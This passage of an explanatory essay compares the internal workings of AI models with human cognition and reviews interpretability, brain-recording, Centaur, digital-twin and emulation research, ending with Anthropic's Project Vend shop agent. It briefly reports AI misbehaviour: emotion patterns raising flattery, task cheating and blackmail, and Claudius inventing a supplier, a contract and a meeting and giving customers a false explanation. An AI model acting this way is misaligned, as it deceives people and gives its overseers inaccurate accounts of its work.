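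People also misreport their own thinking. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they didn't make, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring it. But Dehaene and Naccache add that people can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well. Someone who has just carried a 1 can usually say so, so Haiku's mistake about its own method would be unusual in a person.

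Haiku also uses this method outside explicit sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a date most people would look up or guess. The year before the journal began was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to report. The addition case shows that a trained AI can reach the same answer as a human by an unfamiliar route, but not how often this happens.

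### Keeping track of what characters believe

A model that passes false-belief tests might be tracking what each character believes or only matching familiar patterns of words. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the mechanism in three open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote short stories in which two people at a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a different drink. They asked the model what one person believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

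As the model reads, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Next to each drink, it stores the marks of the person and container that go with it. To answer a question about a person and a container, the model uses their marks to find the matching entry, which gives it the mark of the right drink. It then uses that mark to retrieve the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

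The researchers tested this account by copying the model's activity from one story into another just before it produced its answer. In the story that received the activity, beer was mentioned first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. In the story the activity came from, tea was mentioned first and was the correct answer. When they copied activity from after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers, the model output "tea". When they copied activity from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The activity in those layers must therefore have represented "the drink mentioned first" rather than "tea".

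This is good evidence of an orderly procedure, because no simple association between words would lead to "beer". However, much of the procedure isn't specifically about minds. If each person knows only about the container they filled, the model can answer by recording who filled what. The result most relevant to social understanding comes from stories that state whether one person can watch the other. If Bob can see Carla, the model also marks that relation, uses the mark to look up what Carla did, and adds this to its record of what Bob knows.

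Prakash and colleagues ran each test on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results can't explain failures such as GPT-4o's mistake about the snake in the toolbox. They did find the same mechanism in a separate set of stories about beliefs.

Nobody knows whether people use a similar procedure. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found that a brain region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet was more active when people read about false beliefs than about out-of-date photographs. Their scans showed where the brain processes false beliefs, but not the steps involved. People probably couldn't rely on lookbacks as heavily as Llama does, because human memory for wording fades within seconds, while the model can return to any earlier word exactly as it first processed it.

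### A workspace made of words

According to global workspace theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work, such as keeping us upright, without our awareness. A small part of the brain's information becomes available to many circuits at once, and we can talk about and reason with this part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported something similar in Anthropic's models.

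They looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h be the activity at one layer, and let h_final be the activity at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. They measured how a small change in h would affect h_final, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying the activity by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that they can describe with a few of these words. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity at any layer.

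When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar replacements on 50 questions that need an unstated step. The answer matched the new word 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

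Other replacements affected some tasks and left others alone. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Normal answer | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

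A person can likewise speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space words at each token across many layers, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the same method showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order. A model might therefore go through the same intermediate results as a person even if it does each addition differently, as Haiku did with 36 and 59. Models also had trouble not thinking about something. When the researchers told them to ignore a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the topic appeared in the J-space more often than when the researchers didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

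Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a mathematical blend of two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other.

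Large differences remain. Human working memory usually holds three or four items, while the J-space can hold about 25 words, though Dehaene and Naccache say these amount to only about six coherent ideas. Loops between brain areas can sustain a thought for as long as we attend to it. A language model passes its activity through the layers once for each token, so it can think for longer only by writing text and reading it back. Its workspace also seems to consist of words, while people can hold a picture or a tune in mind. That difference may come from the measurement method, which finds only concepts that the model can name with a single token.

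Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment and revised the work partly in response to their questions, so they were not entirely detached reviewers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and his response appears with theirs in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### Emotions without lasting moods

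In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents feelings. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

These patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger if he said he had taken 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than if he said 1,000, so it reflected a danger he hadn't noticed.

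The patterns also have a human-like arrangement, differing mainly in how pleasant the emotion is and then in how intense it is. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. This is weak evidence of human-like feeling, because Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a much simpler program that represents word meanings might give a similar result.

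They learned more by changing the patterns. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. If one activity scores d points more than another, the model should choose it with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern as the model read about an activity, the activity's score rose by an average of 212 points, enough to raise its chance of being chosen over an equal rival from 50 to about 77 per cent. Strengthening "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points, enough to cut that chance from 50 to about 15 per cent. The researchers also report that emotion patterns affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail. We might expect the same emotions to have these effects in a person.

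Human feelings also last. Someone who has just had a fright stays tense while talking about something else, partly because stress hormones are still in her blood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activity that tracked a character's mood throughout a conversation and found no convincing example. The patterns they found represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current words. The model can use earlier emotional passages when they become relevant, so it may behave consistently without having anything like a mood in between. Luo Lab, a Stanford research group, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

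### Which objects belong together

Researchers can also ask people and models to sort the same things. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues used an odd-one-out task with 1,854 objects. Given an apple, a pear and a hammer, for example, most people pick the hammer. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements from AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. They then looked for the 66 numbers per object that best predicted the choices.

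In this kind of analysis, the similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The probability that object k is the odd one out, leaving i and j as the pair, is:

P(k) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

Suppose the apple and pear have a similarity of 3, and the hammer has a similarity of 1 with each. The formula then gives the hammer a 79 per cent chance of being picked, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess.

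Many of the 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. The objects formed groups like those in human judgements. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' concepts share basic features with human concepts but are not identical to them.

But the researchers derived these dimensions from the models' answers, not from activity inside the networks. The study is therefore good evidence that models group objects much as people do, but little evidence of how they do it. People have also written a great deal about apples and pears as fruit, so a model trained on their writing should learn to group the two together.

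### Brain recordings and linear fit

Comparisons with brain recordings do use the models' internal activity. Researchers give the same sentences to people and to a model, and try to predict the response y of each small part of the brain from the model's numbers x₁, x₂ and so on:

y ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Researchers fit the weights w on some of the sentences and test the formula on the rest. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models this way. The best ones predicted nearly all of the predictable variation in two sets of recordings. But brain recordings are noisy. In one of these sets, even an ideal model could reach a correlation of only about 0.3, so a perfect score there meant predicting roughly a tenth of the total variation.

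In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported on brain recordings from about 100 hours of everyday conversation by four patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Activity inside Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, predicted the patients' brain activity in conversations that the researchers had not used to fit the prediction weights. Whisper's activity was a better predictor than traditional linguistic categories such as speech sounds and parts of speech.

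A good fit doesn't require a shared mechanism. A mercury thermometer relies on a liquid that expands and an electronic one on a change in electrical resistance, but they agree almost perfectly because both respond to temperature. A brain and a language model might likewise agree because both respond to what a sentence is about.

The formula may also compute something that the model does not. Suppose that one brain region responds to the sum of two numbers, while a model only stores the numbers separately, as x₁ and x₂. With both weights set to 1, the formula adds the numbers and predicts the brain's response perfectly, although the model has not added them.

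In practice, the fit may come from even simpler things, such as when the recordings were made or how long the sentences were. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed several sets of recordings, including one that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Many studies split the data at random, so the test included sentences recorded within seconds of those used to choose the weights. Brain responses drift slowly, so neighbouring recordings are similar whatever the person is reading. With a random split, a predictor based only on which recordings were close together in time did better than the language models. With a fairer split, sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words explained most of what GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, could predict.

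Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that models that were better at predicting the next word fit brain activity better, and suggested that the brain predicts words too. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offered another explanation. They found that the parts of a model that fit brain activity well were also useful for many other tasks, such as translating English into German. A model could therefore fit the brain because both need generally useful information about language, even if only the model learns by prediction.

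In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticized vision research more broadly. They argued that networks can predict brain activity while relying on quite different features of an image from those the brain uses, and that researchers should change one feature at a time to see which ones matter. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that such failures count against particular networks, not against using networks to express and test theories of the brain.

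The best answer to the critics of language studies is an experiment that Greta Tuckute and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted GPT-2 XL to brain responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to choose new sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the brain's language areas. In people who had not taken part before, responses were about 86 per cent higher than normal for the activating sentences and 98 per cent lower for the suppressing ones. Slow drift in the recordings could not have produced this result. The model had captured something real about which sentences strongly activate these areas, though perhaps not how the areas process them.

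Even a perfect fit to the brain's language areas would barely test social understanding, because those areas are mostly separate from the regions that respond when people think about beliefs. A match there suggests that a model represents sentences somewhat as we do, but not that it works out Sally's beliefs as we do.

### Do all good models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks come to represent the world in similar ways, even when they learn from different kinds of data, because the data reflect the same world. As evidence, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to models trained on images, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as most alike. More capable language models matched the image models more closely.

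If the hypothesis is true, an AI that had never read human writing might still share many of our concepts, so a mind of another origin would not have to be wholly alien. But the highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a strong match with some noise or a poor match with large differences still to explain. Photographs also reflect human interests, since people decide what to photograph. A fairer test would use an AI trained on data that nobody had selected for human interest.

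### How far the likeness extends

Researchers made many predictions about models from ordinary human knowledge, such as that replacing "spider" with "ant" would produce the answer 6, and they were often right. This suggests that a model's thinking is related to human intuition. The evidence is strongest for concepts and for the order of some reasoning steps. Within a single step, such as one addition, the model's method can be quite unlike ours. Researchers have not yet found anything inside a model that works like a mood, or like a thought that the brain keeps going without words.

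The methods are best at finding things that people have names for, so they probably make models look more human than they are. Researchers label features with human concepts, and the J-space consists of words from a human vocabulary. Most of a model's activity lies outside the J-space. Much of this activity seems to be routine tracking of grammar and layout, but some of it may be reasoning that no one has learned to recognise.

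The evidence about humans is also incomplete. Dehaene and Naccache write that replacing one thought with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Claude, "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Until someone can do something similar in a brain, we can describe the steps a model takes to reach an answer in more detail than the steps a person takes.

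## Systems between a brain copy and a design from scratch

The original claim compared copies of brains with minds that take nothing from people. Language models fit neither description because they learn from human writing, and some newer systems draw on more than writing. Researchers have trained models on what people did in psychology experiments, had models imitate particular individuals, and proposed AI that uses circuits or recordings from the brain. Such a system might give the answers people give without following the steps people use to reach them, or learn the way people do without having human motives.

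### A model trained on ten million choices

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

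To train Centaur, Binz and colleagues left Llama's existing parameters unchanged and adjusted only a small added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They counted errors only on the human choices, not on the surrounding text. The data from the experiments contained about 250 million tokens, while Meta had trained Llama on about 15 trillion, so most of what Centaur has learned about people comes from ordinary writing.

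The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur's average was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had written for particular experiments. Reversing the logarithm turns these scores into typical probabilities (strictly, geometric averages), which are easier to compare:

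| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling game with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The gambling game was a modest change, since the training data included similar games with two options and with more than three. The training data contained no logical reasoning, but Centaur's result on the logical reasoning questions is weaker than it looks. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, a program that gave each answer an equal chance would have scored 20 per cent.

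In one experiment on social understanding, participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in simple economic games. Centaur, in the role of a participant, was right 64 per cent of the time about people but only 35 per cent about the agent. The human participants were also worse at predicting the agent, a weakness that a good imitation of them should reproduce.

### Predicting a choice and making one

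A model can predict a person's choices well and still choose very differently when it makes its own choices. Suppose she plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. Machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent, but after round 50 they swap. She plays A until she notices the change, and switches to B in round 58. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will correctly predict 98 of her 99 choices after the first. But if it plays by that rule, starting with A, it will never switch, so it can expect to win about 50 times, while she can expect to win about 76.

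*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a game like this one. Centaur predicted another player's choices better than Llama did. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play was more normal. The study compared the models with a standard mathematical model of learning, not a person, so the results show a gap between Centaur's predictions and its own play more clearly than a gap between Centaur and people.

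Their other two tests did use human data. In one game, people try the less familiar option more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur. Binz and colleagues, using different measures, had reported that Centaur won about as much as people in the same game and explored in a similar way. In the other test, people have to work out a rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this task, and it made far more mistakes than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

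*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tests whether Centaur follows instructions, using the four tasks it had predicted best. The researchers replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A person would have pressed J, but Centaur kept predicting the choices that the original participants had made under the real instructions, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only a list of past choices, it still beat those models on two tasks. It predicted best with the real instructions, so it makes some use of them, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate.

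Centaur's memory is also unlike ours. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics complained Centaur recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports similar findings from Bowers, who had earlier criticised comparisons between vision networks and brains. The long recall is unsurprising, since a language model's record of earlier text doesn't fade. Binz and colleagues had found that people took longer over choices for which Centaur's predictions were less certain, so the model could help predict human reaction times even though the times it produced were not humanlike.

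*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and that the same method could fit data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a model shares human mechanisms. I think both objections hold against Centaur as a theory of the mind, though they don't make its predictions less accurate.

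A newer method produces models that people can read. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, which uses a language model to write short programs, each representing a possible way of making the choices in an experiment. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by psychologists. Because the steps in each program are explicit, researchers can test whether people follow them.

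### Agents built from interviews

Centaur learned from thousands of people at once, while Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to represent the country, and had an AI interview each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. To create an "agent" for each person, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They did not retrain the model, so all its information about the person came from about 6,500 words of conversation.

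The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games, then did it all again two weeks later. People don't always give the same answer twice, and Park and colleagues adjusted for this. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions, and two weeks later she repeats 81 of her answers and changes 19. If her agent matches 69 of the original answers, its adjusted accuracy is:

69 / 81 ≈ 0.85, or 85 per cent

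These are the study's average figures for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The adjustment is reasonable because we can't expect an agent to predict answers that the person herself changes. But as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, an adjusted score of 85 per cent does not mean that the agent gave her answer 85 times out of 100. Random guessing would match 27 answers out of 100, or 33 per cent after the same adjustment. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political views reached 71 per cent, so the interview added 14 points.

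The economic games come closer to testing motives, because participants played for real money. In these games, the agents based on interviews made errors about as large as those of agents given only demographic facts.

The agents also took part in five social science experiments. They reproduced the same four results as the human participants, but in three of the four, the agents' effect was more than three times as large. Researchers measure these effects by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. If the agents answered too much alike, the spread would be too small and the effect would look too large, even if the difference was realistic.

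### Digital twins in new experiments

A larger test a year later was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Similar twins had reached an adjusted accuracy of 88 per cent in an earlier study. Peng and colleagues asked the twins and the people they were based on the same questions in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

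They measured accuracy by how far apart the two answers were. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 when the person says 5 is off by one-sixth of the range, so its accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question:

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
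| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the twins hundreds of personal answers made them barely more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation more, so the twins got somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

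Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they compared each agent with its person across many questions. Suppose that nearly everyone rates honesty 9 out of 10 and traffic jams 2. A model with no information about you will predict this pattern and score a high correlation across the two questions, but it can't predict whether you or your neighbour cares more about honesty. Peng and colleagues' measure tests how well a model predicts such differences between people, which matters more for an imitation of one person.

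The problem persisted when the researchers tried better models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation was 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, although the researchers suspect that how they presented the questions may have contributed.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers differed from its own person's by 25 per cent of the scale, but from those of a model given the person's demographic facts by only 13 per cent. An individual emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom defined it, has to resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else, but these twins mostly resembled a stereotype. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that models' estimates of personality from a person's writing usually stayed close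 to the average, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

Twins were also too rational, knowing facts that their originals didn't and choosing the textbook answer more often. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares such twins to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, and suggests that training on feedback may reward correct answers over intuitive ones.

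The default effect is people's tendency to keep whichever option someone has selected for them in advance. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the twins had probably learned the classic result from their training text. If so, they reproduced the human answer from that text, whereas people keep the default whether or not they have heard of the effect.

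### Parts of a brain

Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrows features from the brain. The borrowing can be slight, as in the image-recognition network CORnet-S, whose brain-like layout hardly changed the mistakes it made. A partial emulation would borrow much more. It would accurately reproduce some of the brain's workings, such as how the cortex learns, but not enough of them to behave like a person.

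Bostrom and others feared that research towards emulation would first produce AI that copies only parts of the brain. Scientists will understand some parts before others, and developers can use each part as soon as it works. They could build a useful machine with only the parts that make it capable, before they have everything an emulation needs to reproduce a person, including her affections and conscience.

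Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation needs 20 parts, that five of them are enough for a capable AI, and that scientists work them out in random order. The AI will then arrive before the emulation unless the last part they solve is one of the five, so it will come first 75 per cent of the time. Developers would probably work on the five useful parts first, which would raise that figure.

Such an AI might learn as efficiently as a child but have none of the feelings that make a child want approval or dislike hurting others. It also would not have had parents or friends, and even a complete human brain needs company to develop social understanding, as the studies of deaf children with little early conversation show. People used to human minds might also trust the AI too readily because parts of it worked like a brain.

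Shortcuts in emulation research could lead to the same result. Scientists might train networks to fill gaps in their measurements, as with the fly's visual system, but it is easier to find a replacement that works than one that works in the same way as the original. A model with such replacements might behave like the person it was copied from for half a minute, then diverge from her as it learned by rules that no human brain uses.

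One way to reduce the risk would be to copy only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes by which it learns. This would avoid showing AI developers how humans learn, but a copy that can't learn would have little advantage over a language model.

### Byrnes's case for mapping

Byrnes expects AIs trained by reward to be ruthless by default, and he shares much of this worry about emulation projects. He still supports connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, because he thinks it would reveal more about human motives than about human intelligence.

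Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning procedure throughout. Small studies have already measured most of what a complete map would show about a typical patch of it, so a map would give AI developers little extra help. Innate drives come mainly from the other system, which includes the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He describes this as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers work out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take three centuries at that rate.

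A wiring map could show which groups are worth studying first, though it would not label the one responsible for compassion. If researchers learned how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to give an AI something equivalent. That AI would have a human motive without being a copy of anyone, which is almost the reverse of what Bostrom feared.

The plan requires funders to tell safe brain research from dangerous brain research in advance. Critics doubt they can, and point out that AI safety researchers have sometimes sped up AI while trying to make it safer. Byrnes answers that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal closely, not to reject them all. He thinks the risk lies in discovering how a brain works out something new, and that copying what a particular brain knows would add little danger, since language models already apply existing knowledge very well.

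### Training AI on brain recordings

Researchers could also try to pass on human ways of thinking by training AI on recordings of brain activity. In one simple version, people and a network look at the same pictures. If two pictures produce similar activity in people's brains, training pushes the network to represent them similarly too. The measure that training tries to reduce then has two parts:

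L = L_task + λ × L_brain

L_task measures how badly the network performs its task, such as naming the pictures, and L_brain measures how much its activity differs from the recordings. The weight λ sets how much L_brain counts. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the network may match the recordings well but perform its task badly.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, discuss training on brain data as one of several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They hope it would help AI learn from few examples and handle unfamiliar situations as people do. They also propose working out the objectives that guide the brain's learning, including its rewards, and using them to train AI. This might give AI something like human motives, whereas training on brain recordings would mainly give it human representations.

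Mineault and colleagues would rather copy particular human strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, than copy everything. Humans also fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and great intelligence doesn't make them good. Selecting strengths this way assumes that engineers can separate them from related traits, but loyalty to friends and hostility to outsiders, for example, may depend on some of the same circuits.

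Training on brain recordings also has two problems. Adding L_brain to the training rewards a network for matching brain activity, even if it produces the match by a different method from the brain's. There is also far less brain data than text. At 150 words a minute, the 100 hours of conversation that Goldstein and colleagues recorded from four patients would come to about 900,000 words, while a language model's training text contains trillions of tokens.

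### What experts expect

Experts have disagreed about whether emulation would contribute much to human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most, allowing more than one choice. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose whole-brain emulation. Among respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human), 46 per cent did.

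Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied. Even if they were a random sample, finding none who favoured emulation would be compatible with up to about 10 per cent of such authors favouring it. That is still far below 46 per cent, but people who attend a conference on human-level AI are not a random sample either, since many go because they already take unusual routes to it seriously.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of it in principle, but that the first such system would most likely be a machine-learning AI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

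Opinions like these are weak evidence about which route will come first, because nobody has a record of successful forecasts about building minds. The rapid progress of trained AI since 2013 and the small size of the brains that scientists have completely mapped so far are better reasons to expect AI before emulation. The surveys are even weaker evidence about how emulations and AIs would think, because Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches, and Caviola and Saad asked about experience. Correct answers to both questions would not show whether an emulation or an AI would understand why a friend was upset.

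## Observations of AI agents at work

In a test, a researcher chooses the question, usually knows the right answer and gets a reply within minutes. Real work can last for weeks and involves unplanned events and people with their own goals. AI systems now do some of this work as agents. A program runs a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as email or a web browser, and shows it the result of each action before the model chooses the next one. People who watch agents at work sometimes see behavior that no one would have thought to test for.

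Observation is weaker than experiment in other ways. Nobody can run the same month twice with one thing changed, so causes are hard to separate. The records often have gaps, and they rarely include people doing the same job under the same conditions for comparison. Agents that do something bizarre also attract more attention than the many that don't.

### A shopkeeper called Claudius

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report, describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the office chat system to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the shelves and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

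Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It took up a customer's suggestion of pre-orders and announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees tried hard to make it misbehave, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

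Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. One of them pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers, so the discount applied to nearly everything it sold. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A soft-hearted human shopkeeper might have given the same discounts, but would probably have remembered deciding to stop. Claudius could not access the shop's whole history at once and relied on notes, so its memory system may have caused part of this failure, as with the models that lost their plans between moves in ARC-AGI-3.

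### The blue blazer

On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee of the company pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

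Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, though its email tool couldn't send real ones. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, where it was supposedly told that someone had made it believe it was human as a joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

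Anthropic does not know what triggered this behaviour. Some people with memory disorders also invent events to fill gaps and sincerely insist that they happened, but nobody would expect this of a healthy shopkeeper. The details probably came from human writing, since the address is from a television series and a blazer is standard clothing for a businessman.

### Newer models and stricter procedures

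In December a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), described what happened after the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shop largely stopped having money-losing weeks, and it expanded to New York and London. These improvements can't all be attributed to the newer models, because Anthropic changed many other things. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It had a better browser and a customer database, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before replying. Its customers were also getting tired of asking for discounts.

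Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". It is hard to imagine two human colleagues doing this, or to see what goal it served.

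Customers could still fool the agents. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were enthusiastic until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for less than the minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote on the manager's name and then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

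Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because they ran the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". An observer who thought of Claudius as an eager, gullible friend would have predicted the discounts and the onion contract, but not its claim about wearing a blazer.

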